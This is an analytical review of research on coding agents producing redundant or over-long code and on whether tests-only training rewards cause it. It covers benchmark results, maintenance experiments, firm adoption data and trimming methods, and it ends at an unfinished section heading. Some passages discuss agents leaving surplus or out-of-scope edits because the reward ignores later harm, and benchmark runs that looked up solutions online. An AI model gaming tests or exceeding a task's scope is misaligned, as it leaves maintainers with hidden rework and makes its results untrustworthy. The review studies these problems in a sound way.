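Redundancy also varies with the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. The leaderboard has three models at both medium and extra-high effort, and all three wrote less redundant code at the higher setting. Verbosity fell from 0.35 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.23 to 0.16 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.39 to 0.36 for GPT-6 Sol. Three pairs of runs are limited evidence, but they suggest that longer reasoning does not make code wordier and may make it less so. They also show that the same trained model can produce quite different amounts of redundancy without any change to its weights.

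### The prompt experiment

Orlanski and colleagues used two prompts to test whether agents write leaner code when asked. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as unusual defensive checks, trivial wrappers and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution and then tidy it, and includes a similar list. The table gives average verbosity and, in brackets, the share of checkpoints passed.

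| Model | Standard prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.46 (11.2%) | 0.31 (11.2%) | 0.40 (8.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 (10.7%) | 0.24 (9.2%) | 0.30 (9.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 (14.8%) | 0.21 (9.2%) | 0.25 (8.2%) |

The anti-slop prompt cut verbosity by roughly a third and erosion by more in two of the three models. It hardly changed the rate at which quality declined, which was about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint across prompts. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with cleaner code than it started with.

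The reduction shows that the models can avoid much of the redundancy they produce by default. It probably overstates the prompt's effect somewhat, because the listed habits overlap with the patterns used to compute the score. The persistent decline is harder to interpret because the anti-slop prompt for later checkpoints includes the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features", which discourages the agent from merging old copies of code.

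The lower pass rates are weak evidence for the theory that extra lines keep programs from failing. Plan-first removed less redundancy than anti-slop but lost more passes on average (3.6 percentage points compared with 2.4), and GPT-5.3-Codex cut its verbosity by a third without losing any passes. The counts are also small. GPT-5.5 had the biggest drop under anti-slop, from 29 checkpoints passed to 18, and one early mistake can fail every later checkpoint of a problem because the old tests still apply.

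### Patches against reference patches

*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on coding agents neglects their users. It compares agents and people on the same tasks, whereas *SlopCodeBench* compares them on different programs. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, each with a reference patch and hidden tests.

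They kept only the tasks that a model had solved. From both patches they removed new files, files in other languages and changes to tests, so that leftover scripts wouldn't count against the agent. The bloat ratio is then

bloat ratio = characters in the agent's patch ÷ characters in the reference patch

Every model had a ratio above 1.5 on more than 15% of the tasks it solved. Both that share and the average ratio tended to be higher for models released later. Bloat was largely uncorrelated with the number of tasks a model solved, so skill explains little of the trend or the averages.

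The average ratio of patch length to reference length can exceed 1 even when an agent has no overall tendency to write more. If its patch is twice as long as the reference on half the tasks and half as long on the rest, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25. The 15% figure is less affected by a few extreme patches, but it is also one-sided because it has no matching count of patches much shorter than the reference. Averages are also hard to compare across release dates because each model's average covers only the tasks that model solved, so newer models' averages include tasks that older models failed.

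The reference patches are also a demanding standard because a project accepted them, often after reviewers had asked for cuts, whereas the agent's patch is whatever it had when it stopped. Comparing the agent's patch with a human developer's first draft would be fairer.

Wang and colleagues had two small language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label what the extra length consisted of in every solved patch that was longer than its reference. A patch could get several labels.

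- Verbose implementation, the same fix in more code than necessary: about 60%
- Scope creep, changes beyond the task: 50–65%
- Overly defensive code: 20–30%
- Excessive documentation: 20–30%
- Over-engineering, such as needless new classes: about 10%

Scope creep is sprawl, and most of the rest is padding. If these labels are even roughly right, they are awkward for faul_sname's explanation, in which defensive checks pile up because they prevent failures. Defensive code appears in a minority of the longer patches. Reformatting an unrelated function, which counts as scope creep, doesn't help to pass a test at all. (Sprawl could still pay occasionally, if changing more places makes it likelier that the agent hits the one the hidden tests examine.)

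The labels may not be even roughly right. Wang and colleagues told the judges to assume that the reference patch was "the minimal, optimal solution" and to give at least one reason for the extra length, so a judge could not answer that the longer patch was better or that the extra code was useful. Sebastian is scathing about such judges in general, comparing their one-to-ten scores to a random number generator and noting that models can change their preference between two solutions when someone renames the solutions. Choosing from defined categories is easier than scoring, but the criticism still partly applies.

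In a second round of judging in the same paper, both judges found at least one difference in behaviour between the agent's patch and the reference in 57% of solved patches, even though both patches pass the tests. About a third handled edge cases differently, and around a fifth left out something that the reference included. This raises another doubt about the comparison, since some of the difference in length may reflect differences in what the patches do.

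### When model code is shorter

Older studies often found the opposite. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared correct model-written functions with the reference solutions in HumanEval+, a benchmark of small self-contained functions. The models' code typically had fewer lines but was slightly more complex. Kadam's review takes the phrase "shorter yet more complicated" from this paper. Claude 3 was an exception, with code that was both shorter and less complex, apparently because it called library functions instead of writing out the logic. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024), a paper on detecting machine-written code, also found that models solved programming puzzles more concisely than people solved the same puzzles.

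This is partly because a coding puzzle fixes the inputs and outputs and requires only one function, so the model has no neighbouring functions to rename, no files to duplicate and little reason to guard against bad input.

The result also depends on whether a study measures line count, complexity or redundancy. Rewriting a ten-line loop with two conditions as a one-line expression with the same conditions cuts the line count by nine but leaves the complexity unchanged. If the new expression has a third condition, the code is shorter but more complex. Neither line count nor complexity measures redundancy, and the share of redundant lines doesn't measure a program's length.

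Studies that use composite scores disagree even more. The maintainability index combines the code's length, branching and variety of symbols into one number, and a higher number means the code is easier to maintain. *code_transformed* (2025) found that models' Python was more complex than human code but tended to score higher on maintainability. In contrast, *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found in an experiment with programmers that solutions written with a language model's help had significantly more lines and a lower index, 76.1 compared with 86.0 for unassisted ones. But the assisted solutions also ran successfully more often, so some of the extra lines probably belonged to working features that the unassisted programmers hadn't finished.

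A third possible explanation is the age of the models. Dou and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, before reinforcement learning on tests became as central to training as it is now. If that training lengthens code, older models should write shorter code. Running current models on HumanEval+ and counting lines again would help separate the effect of the models' age from that of the task, and would take little effort.

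Counting lines is the crudest measure, but it works rather well. Sebastian found the change in the number of lines a "surprisingly effective metric" for sloppy code, but warned that it would stop working once anyone trained models to reduce it. In *SlopCodeBench*, total lines of code predicted the cost of the next checkpoint better than erosion or the components of verbosity did.

### What the figures can show about training

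These measurements show that when building programs from scratch, many models, though not all of the newest, write more redundant code than people do, and that models' patches are often longer than the reference patch. None of the studies varied the training, so a difference between two models can't show the effect of the reward, as with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The figures can still rule out some simple versions of the hypothesis. If more training on tests always made code more redundant, verbosity should rise as models get better at passing tests. Among OpenAI's models, verbosity fell from 0.50 to 0.32 between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5, while the share of checkpoints passed rose. Among Anthropic's models, verbosity rose slightly from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, while the share passed did not improve. It had then halved by Opus 5.5.

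Rewarding brevity does not guarantee concise code either. Cursor includes succinctness in the reward for Composer 2, but the model scored 0.45, almost exactly the agents' average. This may mean only that the succinctness term was weak, or that it shortened something other than the code, such as the agent's messages.

The recent drop can be interpreted in opposite ways, depending on how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. If the company trained it mainly on single tasks with a reward based only on passing tests, its score of 0.16 would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If the company also penalized redundant code, the score would suggest that changing the reward makes code less verbose. Distinguishing between these explanations would require verbosity scores for one model at several points during its reinforcement learning, or for two copies trained with different rewards.

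## What happens to the code after the task ends

The measurements so far describe code when the agent finishes its task. The hypothesis also requires that surplus code cause harm after the episode ends. Two experiments from 2026 come close to testing this. In each, an agent does the same follow-up task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code.

### One task on two versions of the code

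Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a framework called CodeThread that turns one benchmark task into two linked tasks:

1. Take a real project and delete the bodies of certain functions, keeping their names and parameters.
2. Have an agent write the bodies again from a description. The project's original code serves as the human version.
3. Give the agent the benchmark's original issue to fix, once on each version, and run the benchmark's tests.

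In an example from astropy, a Python library for astronomers, the agent has to rewrite `_cstack`, a function that combines the outputs of two models. The description lists the arguments, the return value, the exception to raise and four implementation steps.

The agent's version counts only if it passes every test that the original code passed. It must also still fail the tests for the issue, since otherwise it would already have solved the later task. Judged by the tests alone, the two starting points are equally good, and a reward based only on tests would give the agent's version full marks.

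The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of later tasks that agents solved when they worked on code written by agents instead of humans. It covers only the tasks for which all four models produced a version that counted.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
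| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 pairings. The drop of 13.1 points is the largest, and some of the other figures come from very few tasks. FeatBench had only 16 shared tasks, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points there amounts to two tasks. The percentages for SWE-Bench Multilingual imply 32 shared tasks, so every difference in that row amounts to one task. Pooling all the runs, including those on tasks the models didn't share, gives a drop of about 5 points, from 53% to 48%. On the shared tasks, refactoring had the largest average drop, at 8.2 points, and bug fixes the smallest, at 4.1.

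*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, is almost certainly another version of this study, so it adds no independent confirmation. It has the same two-step design and the same four models, and its drops range from 1.0 to 13.0 points. The abstract's claim that agent code "consistently" led to more failures is stronger than the table above supports.

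### What predicted the failures

Patel and colleagues then looked at the 454 cases in which an agent solved the later task on only one of the two versions of the code. The agent succeeded on the human-written version in 292 cases and on the agent-written version in 162. They fitted a regression to 405 of these cases to see which features of the code predicted which version the agent would succeed on.

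The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means a one-unit increase in a feature doubles the odds that only the human version led to success, and a ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lines in the agent's version of the functions | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Extra cyclomatic complexity in that version | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Changed input checks or error handling in that version | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
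| Extra lines in the later patch when it builds on agent code | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| Easier task, going by the other models' success | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

The length of the later patch was predictive, but the length of the inherited code was not. An agent writes the patch after the handover, while working on the second task, and may well write more when it is struggling, so the extra lines could be a symptom of trouble. The patch result is also close to the usual threshold for significance, and one such result is unremarkable in a regression with twelve features.

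The changed checks can cause harm after the episode ends. An agent might add a check that raises an error on input the human code accepts, or silently substitute a default where the human code would stop. These changes resemble the defensive habits that Karpathy joked about. They can pass every existing test and cause a failure only when someone extends the function. But they don't have to make the code longer. In Python, replacing `settings[key]` with `settings.get(key)` makes a missing key return `None` instead of raising an error, without adding a line.

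A language model acting as judge traced the failing test to a difference in behaviour in 54 of 262 failures (21%), but these changes probably explain a larger share of the drop. Each agent ran once per version, so chance alone would produce some mismatches in both directions. Subtracting the 162 mismatches that went the other way from the 292 that contributed to the drop leaves a systematic gap of 130 cases. If none of the 54 failures would have happened on human code, they make up about 40% of that gap, though the true share is lower if similar changes also produced some of the 162 opposite cases. The rest of the gap has no clear explanation, and the whole regression accounts for only a small part of the variation.

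The tests may favour the human version, because the project's developers wrote them for their own code. An agent may choose an equally sensible exception and still fail a test that checks for the original one. However, other parts of the project may also rely on the original behaviour.

The bigger limitation for this hypothesis is that the agents had little room to write too much code. They filled in functions with fixed names and parameters, in files that the prompt listed, from a description that included the steps. They could pad those functions somewhat but had almost no scope to add unnecessary structure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an agent adds unnecessary classes and somebody has to work around them.

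### Three changes in a row

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents more freedom. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent does each task after the first twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Both runs use the same instructions, limits and hidden tests, and the agent has no memory of the earlier tasks apart from the code.

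Five coding systems, each with two language models, produced 1,996 such pairs. All ten combinations solved fewer new tasks when working on their own earlier code, by 5.6 points on average. Run-to-run noise doesn't explain the loss, because on the opening task, where both runs start from identical code, the runs that later continued from their own code scored 1.8 points higher. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

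Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's code still passed the tests from the earlier tasks. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between starting from the agent's code and starting from the developers'.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
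| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |

About nine tenths of the lost tasks come from the middle row, where the agent started from code that was already broken. In the bottom row, neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. On the stricter measure, in the last column, the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to +5.5, so any disadvantage is likely to be small. Removing the few cases where an agent's changes had completed the next task by accident, or where the check failed to run, left the result almost unchanged, at +2.7.

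In one case, a fault in an agent's code spread to its next task. The agent was working on a library for reading patch files and had to add a way to load a patch from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to accept strings in another part of the library. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it read its earlier line-splitting code, copied the approach and failed again.

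This kind of harm fits the hypothesis badly. It reaches later tasks, but it comes from a failure that tests can catch at the time. If the same thing happened in training, a tests-only reward would already give that attempt no reward, and a longer horizon would only add to the existing penalty. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task, which is very different from writing over-long code.

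### Whether extra lines did harm

Pan and colleagues also tested directly whether a larger surplus of lines was associated with failure on the next task, or with more effort. They measured the surplus as how many more lines the agent had changed than the developers had for the same task, using the 619 pairs that remained after they removed the accidental solutions.

Excess lines weren't clearly associated with either failure or effort, but the estimate for effort is much more precise. Only 36 pairs had an agent fail on its own code and succeed on the developers', so the data are compatible with a typical increase in excess lines (one standard deviation) going with anything from half the odds of such a failure to nearly triple. Where both runs succeeded, the same increase went with between 10% fewer and 7% more tokens, so agents apparently did not have to work much harder on top of their own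 larger changes.

These changes were small, though. The developers' patches had a median of 17 changed lines, the median project had fewer than 2,000 lines of Python, and at most two agent changes had accumulated before the last task. In the longer runs of *SlopCodeBench*, total length did predict the cost of the next checkpoint, but a large program costs more to work on even if it has no surplus lines.

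Changing too little can also cause harm. One task was to make a library that reads crontab schedules run under Python 3. The developer defined two missing names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the places that the task exercised. Both changes passed their own tests and the next round. Later code from the project's history relied on the names the developer had defined, so 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version. This comparison somewhat favors the developer, since the later code was built around the developer's solution. A penalty on patch size would have pushed the agent further towards the fix that failed.

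### How far the two experiments conflict

Both teams found that agents solve roughly five fewer tasks in a hundred when they start from agent-written code instead of human-written code. They disagree about whether this is still true when the agent-written code passes its tests. Pan and colleagues' account implies that such code should be as good a starting point as human code, but agents did about five percentage points worse on the agent-written code that Patel and colleagues used, all of which had passed the existing tests.

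The designs differ in ways that could explain this:

| | Patel and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wrote earlier | Bodies of selected functions | One or two complete changes |
| Overlap with the later task | The same functions, by design | The same file in 122 of 200 tasks; 55 tasks are independent of earlier ones |
| Projects | 78, in ten languages | 50, mostly small, in Python |
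| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

The overlap is probably the most important difference. Quirks in inherited code will not much affect an agent that never has to work with that code, and many of Pan and colleagues' tasks did not require it to. They could check this by repeating the comparison on only those tasks that change a file an earlier patch had changed. The kind of project may also matter, since the largest drop in the other experiment came from SWE-Bench Pro, which involves multi-file changes to professional code bases.

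The 647 pairs also include only cases in which the agent had done its earlier work properly, and these tended to be easier. Starting from the developers' code, agents solved 54% of these tasks while keeping all earlier tests passing, compared with 24% of the tasks in the other group. Each comparison is fair because both runs face the same task, but the result may not hold for harder tasks.

The two studies conflict much less on surplus code. Both trace part of the harm to what the inherited code does, and neither finds that its length predicts failure. Pan and colleagues advise practitioners to protect the tests rather than review agents' code for style. Three small tasks in a row are too little evidence for that advice, and an agent did the maintenance in both experiments. A person who has to read 200 lines to find the 40 that matter may have a harder time than an agent that reads all 200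 in seconds.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

Software maintainers judge a patch partly by how much work it will make for them later, so their verdicts offer some evidence of how code affects the people who maintain it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that maintainers would often not have accepted patches from models with high benchmark scores. But maintainers may reject a patch for anything from a missed bug to a badly named variable, and only some of their reasons concern length.

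FrontierCode, which the coding company Cognition launched in June 2026, separates the possible reasons. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks from their own repositories, together with the criteria a patch would have to meet. The criteria fall into several kinds, which differ in whether they would catch over-long code:

| Criterion | How the benchmark checks it | Would it catch over-long code? |
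|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to different function names | No |
| Nothing else broken; build and style checks pass | The project's own commands | Only what its style checker flags, such as unused code |
| Useful tests | The agent's new tests must fail on the old code | No |
| Scope | Limits on which files change, how many lines change and how much the code grows | Yes, for sprawl; for padding only above the limit |
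| Code quality | A language model reads the patch against the maintainer's instructions | Sometimes, if the instructions mention it |

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Limits on scope can be blockers, so a working fix can score zero because it also reorganised a neighbouring file. Readability is usually a non-blocker, so poor readability only lowers the score.

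In the example that Lu and colleagues discuss in detail, the maintainer rejected the code for a reason other than length. The task was to create one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints all of a program's warnings to the standard error stream. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is correct, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each such warning will go there. The maintainer treated this as a blocker. The fault fits the hypothesis in that it is harmless now and causes problems later, but the accepted version has as many lines as the rejected one.

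At the launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. On the 50 hardest it scored 13.4%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Lu and colleagues report totals for each model but don't count rejections by criterion, so one can't work out how many points models lost for excess code. A score of 34.3% could equally come from a model that often writes too much code or from one that never does but often fails to address the actual problem.

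Scores from later in the year are higher, but the test had changed. For version 1.1, Cognition gave a zero to runs that looked up the solution online (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Version 2.0 followed in October. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Epoch AI lists version 2.0 as a separate benchmark, so the rise from 34.3% to 49.1% doesn't measure progress.

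Maintainers who describe their own experience don't always complain about length either. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that open pull requests for Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and that one account opened 12 in under three hours. Much of the AI-written code Lamb sees works but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. Writing a pull request now takes far less effort than reviewing it. This leaves reviewers with extra work after the agent has finished, and would do so even if every patch were as short as possible.

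### What company records show

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) measured that burden on a much larger scale. Their data come from Jellyfish, which tracks engineering teams' work for its customers. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code submissions, reviews and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026.

The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in firms that adopted AI tools with the change over the same period in firms that hadn't yet. Suppose output rises by 40% at adopters and by 10% at the others. The method attributes the 30-point difference to adoption. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tools.

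After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of resolved issues, meaning pieces of work that had reached users, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether the issues had become bigger and found no sign that they had.

A November revision changed the sample and some of these results. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the revision covers 655 firms with data up to August 2026 and finds 44% more lines of code, 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more resolved issues, though the increase in resolved issues is borderline significant. The claim of "no more finished work" is therefore out of date, but lines of code still grew about three times as fast as resolved issues.

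The extra code seems to come mostly from more pull requests rather than from padding in each one. Lines grew by 30% and pull requests by 23%, so lines per pull request grew by about 6%. The November figures also give 6%. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, reports no significant change in pull request size. These results would be hard to reconcile with a model that habitually wrote twice the necessary code, unless people had cut its patches down before submitting them.

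The amount of code per finished issue grew by about 27%, based on the November figures. Some of this growth could be surplus code, if agents spread it over more pull requests. Some could also be work that never ships, or cleanup that wasn't part of any issue. Rework would also raise the figure, because the measure counts lines added, so code that someone writes, discards and rewrites counts twice.

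Reviewers seem to be getting changes of about the usual size that need more rework. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for revision rose from 13% to 25%, while comments per pull request rose by 35% and review time by 49%. The paper's data don't show what was wrong with the changes, and stricter rules may explain part of the increase. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages.

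Reviewers apparently caught many of the faults, whatever they were. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November version, as Woodruff notes, while review labour rose by an estimated 43%. Poor drafts thus created extra work after the agent had finished but before the code reached users, and a reward calculated when the tests pass does not account for that work.

### Why adoption data cannot isolate training

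*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the field study closest to the hypothesis, compared over time software projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Adopters sped up only briefly. Code complexity and warnings from code analysers rose and stayed high, and development later slowed down.

One would expect this pattern if agents left behind code that was hard to work with, but it has other possible explanations. A project that suddenly produces more code will usually collect more warnings and total complexity, even if each line is as good as before. Development may also slow because the initial enthusiasm fades or the easy features are finished. More complex code also isn't necessarily longer.

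Even a perfect estimate of how adopting an AI tool affects code would not isolate the effect of the training objective. Both He et al. and Chen and Stratton compare teams that have an AI tool with teams that don't. When a team adopts one, its code can be affected by the model's pretraining data, its reinforcement learning, the tool's built-in instructions and the habits of the people who type the requests. The team may also take on different work. If the code gets worse, any of these could be the reason, and a model trained without a tests-only reward might have had the same effect.

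The period the data covers makes this even harder. Jellyfish's records run from 2021, when AI tools mostly suggested the next few lines, into 2026, when agents carried out whole tasks. Nearly everything about the tools changed over those years, including the training methods.

Some companies, such as Cursor, both train a model and run the editor people use it in. Such a company could separate these influences by randomly assigning users to versions of the model that differ only in the reward used in training, then recording how much work the next change to each piece of code took.

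## Other causes of over-long code

Other proposed causes of over-long code include the way agents search for a fix, the software around the model, a tendency to comply with the user, the amount of reinforcement learning, and the wording of the prompt. These explanations do not depend on the length of time the reward covers. Such an explanation competes with the training hypothesis only if the excess would persist under a reward that penalized the problems caused by the extra code. If it only describes how surplus code gets into a patch, the reward may still explain why the model leaves it there.

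### Leftovers from the search for a fix

An agent often needs several attempts to fix a bug, and edits from failed attempts can remain in the final patch. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) traces excess code to these leftover edits. In its main example, an agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel by changing 21 lines over three rounds of editing and testing. Three of those lines, identical to the human fix, would have been enough.

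Their algorithm, also called TRIM, takes edits out and reruns the tests to see whether the fix still works:

1. Replay the agent's run, keep the edits that survive in the final patch, and group them by round.
2. Remove one whole round, starting with the last. If the tests still pass and the patch is shorter, the removal stands; otherwise, restore the edits.
3. Regroup the surviving edits by file and do the same for each file.
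4. Do the same for each single edit.

Each stage repeats until it can remove nothing more. In the kernel example, the process removes the first two rounds entirely, then two of the three edits in the last round. Starting with large groups saves test runs, which matters because one kernel test takes about half an hour. A standard method that works on the final patch alone removed about as much code but needed twice as many test runs.

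TRIM removed between 17.9% and 32.9% of the changed lines in kernel patches, depending on the agent system. On SWE-bench Verified, it removed 20% of the changed lines in files that already existed, and 327 of 330 patches still passed the hidden tests. Most of those 327 patches contained no removable edits, and TRIM shortened only 90.

Some removable edits don't come from abandoned attempts. In the kernel example, two of the four surplus edits were made in the round that succeeded. Removing whole rounds accounted for only about a third to two thirds of the lines that the full procedure removed. TRIM also can't shorten an edit that is partly necessary. When Mathai and colleagues applied the verbosity measure from *SlopCodeBench* to the 90 shortened patches, they found that TRIM had removed only 19% of the redundant lines the agents had added to source files. The rest were in edits that the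 tests required.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested the idea of leftovers more directly. They took 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, and traced every block to the step that last wrote it. Then they reverted each block on its own and reran the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 3,987 blocks of code could each be reverted without making the tests fail. Only 154 of these (4%) came from debugging steps, while 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing what it presented as its fix.

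Agents added little of the extra code after finishing a fix. In runs that continued after the agent's own tests first passed, the code at that point already had 98% as many blocks as the final version.

The labels could miss some leftovers, since a failed first fix may count as fixing, as may an experiment that the agent later rewrote. But only a tenth of the code blocks came from revisions, and these were unneeded only slightly more often than first attempts (29% compared with 25%). Leftovers may also have been more common in the runs that Mathai and colleagues studied, because their SWE-bench runs all used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and kernel bugs may take more attempts to fix.

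Before the main experiments, Goel and colleagues committed to looking for "training-time causes" if debugging accounted for less than 15% of unneeded edits. The share was 26% across all edits and fell below 15% only when they counted code alone, a change they made after a pilot. "Training-time causes" also covers more than the reward. To fix the problem, they recommend cutting unneeded code from the example solutions that models learn to imitate.

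Where leftovers do occur, the reward may be why they stay. Mathai and colleagues write that the agent "has no incentive to remove them" once it has a passing solution, which is close to the training hypothesis. A tests-only reward is the same for the 3-line fix and the 21-line one, while cleaning up takes extra steps and might break something. Surplus code would then come from the search, and because of the reward it would remain even if it didn't raise the pass rate.

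Missing incentives may not fully explain over-long code, because agents are also bad at shortening it. Mathai and colleagues asked agents to shrink finished patches, and between 3.8% and 44.9% of the results were invalid, for instance because the bug came back or the patch grew. When invalid results were counted as no reduction, the agents removed at most 13.4% of the lines. This doesn't count against the hypothesis, since a skill that training never rewarded might well be weak. But a reward for small patches might not be enough to teach that skill quickly.

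### The system around the model

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and decides when it runs. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared 28 program-repair systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. On the tasks they solved, all 28 changed more lines on average than the developers had. The median system changed 121.78% more, which makes its average patch about 2.2 times the size of the reference patch. The surplus varied with the design:

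| Design choice | Average surplus in changed lines |
|---|---|
| Revises its patch repeatedly | +406% |
| Does not | +96% |
| Shows the model code selected by its structure | +73% |
| Lets the system select code as it goes | +106% |
| Gives access to the full repository | +221% |
| Shows a fixed window of code | +300% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that features meant to make a system more capable also enlarge its patches. Broad context only partly fits this pattern, since the fixed window was associated with the largest patches. How a system organises the code it shows the model may affect patch size more than how much code it shows.

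None of these choices varied on its own, because the systems also differ in their models, prompts and tools. The SWE-agent harness had a surplus of 276% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4,462% with a small open model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a surplus of 18% in Agentless, which follows fixed steps, and 1,009% in SWE-agent, where the model chooses each step. Deleting extra tests and bug-reproduction scripts at the end would probably close much of that gap, because 136 of SWE-agent's 168 successful patches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet included such files and none of Agentless's did. Luo and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causes.

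Goel and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, about 91% of the code blocks that Claude Opus 5 wrote were needed to pass the tests, and the figure was between 90% and 91% in two other harnesses. Three models averaged 92.6% in Claude Code and 92.3% in Copilot CLI. But within Copilot CLI, the share ranged from 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. So in these harnesses, the excess depends mostly on the model. All the harnesses let the model revise its work freely, though, so the comparison can't show whether repeated revision enlarges patches.

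The same study raises doubts about the size of the surplus. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to the figure from Luo and colleagues. However, 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. Counting only code, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developers. The added tests were also useful, catching 68% of the small bugs the researchers planted. But on a second set of 113 longer tasks, mostly new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

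The averaging method also matters. Luo and colleagues average the ratios for individual tasks. Like the bloat ratio, this average can show a surplus even if the agent writes no more code overall. The figure of 0.86 avoids this problem because it is a ratio of total line counts.

Whether agents write more unneeded code than developers depends on how it is measured. Judged by the tests, 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded on average, compared with 14% of a developer's. Goel and colleagues also tried a stricter check, which counts untested code as needed if it behaves like the developers' patch. This lowered the shares to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. The check favours developers because it compares their code with their own patch.

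DeepSWE, one of the 28 systems, is an open agent whose training relied on reinforcement learning. Its surplus was 70%, well below the median. A simple version of the training hypothesis would predict a large surplus, but this result is only weak evidence against it because there is no figure for the same model before that training.

### A second model that shortens patches

Luo and colleagues propose a remedy called RECAP, which leaves the original system unchanged and passes its finished patch to a second model, the refiner. They built 5,540 training examples, mostly by having a language model inflate a developer's patch or write a long one from scratch. The refiner, based on the small open model Qwen-3.5-27B, first learned to imitate the concise versions. It then learned to prefer the developer's patch to its own longer attempts.

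Across four systems, the refiner cut the average surplus from 242% to 4%, while the number of solved tasks, out of 500, changed by between −4 and +24. The systems solved an average of 325 tasks before refinement, 276 with a refiner that had only learned to imitate, and 332 with the full version, which added the second stage. The full version also restructured code. In one patch, it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks with a loop.

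Much of the extra code in the original patches was therefore not needed to pass the tests, as the hypothesis requires. The refiner also shows that training can make patches concise without much loss of correctness, but not what made them long, because training can shorten patches without reversing the cause of their length.

### Compliance with the user

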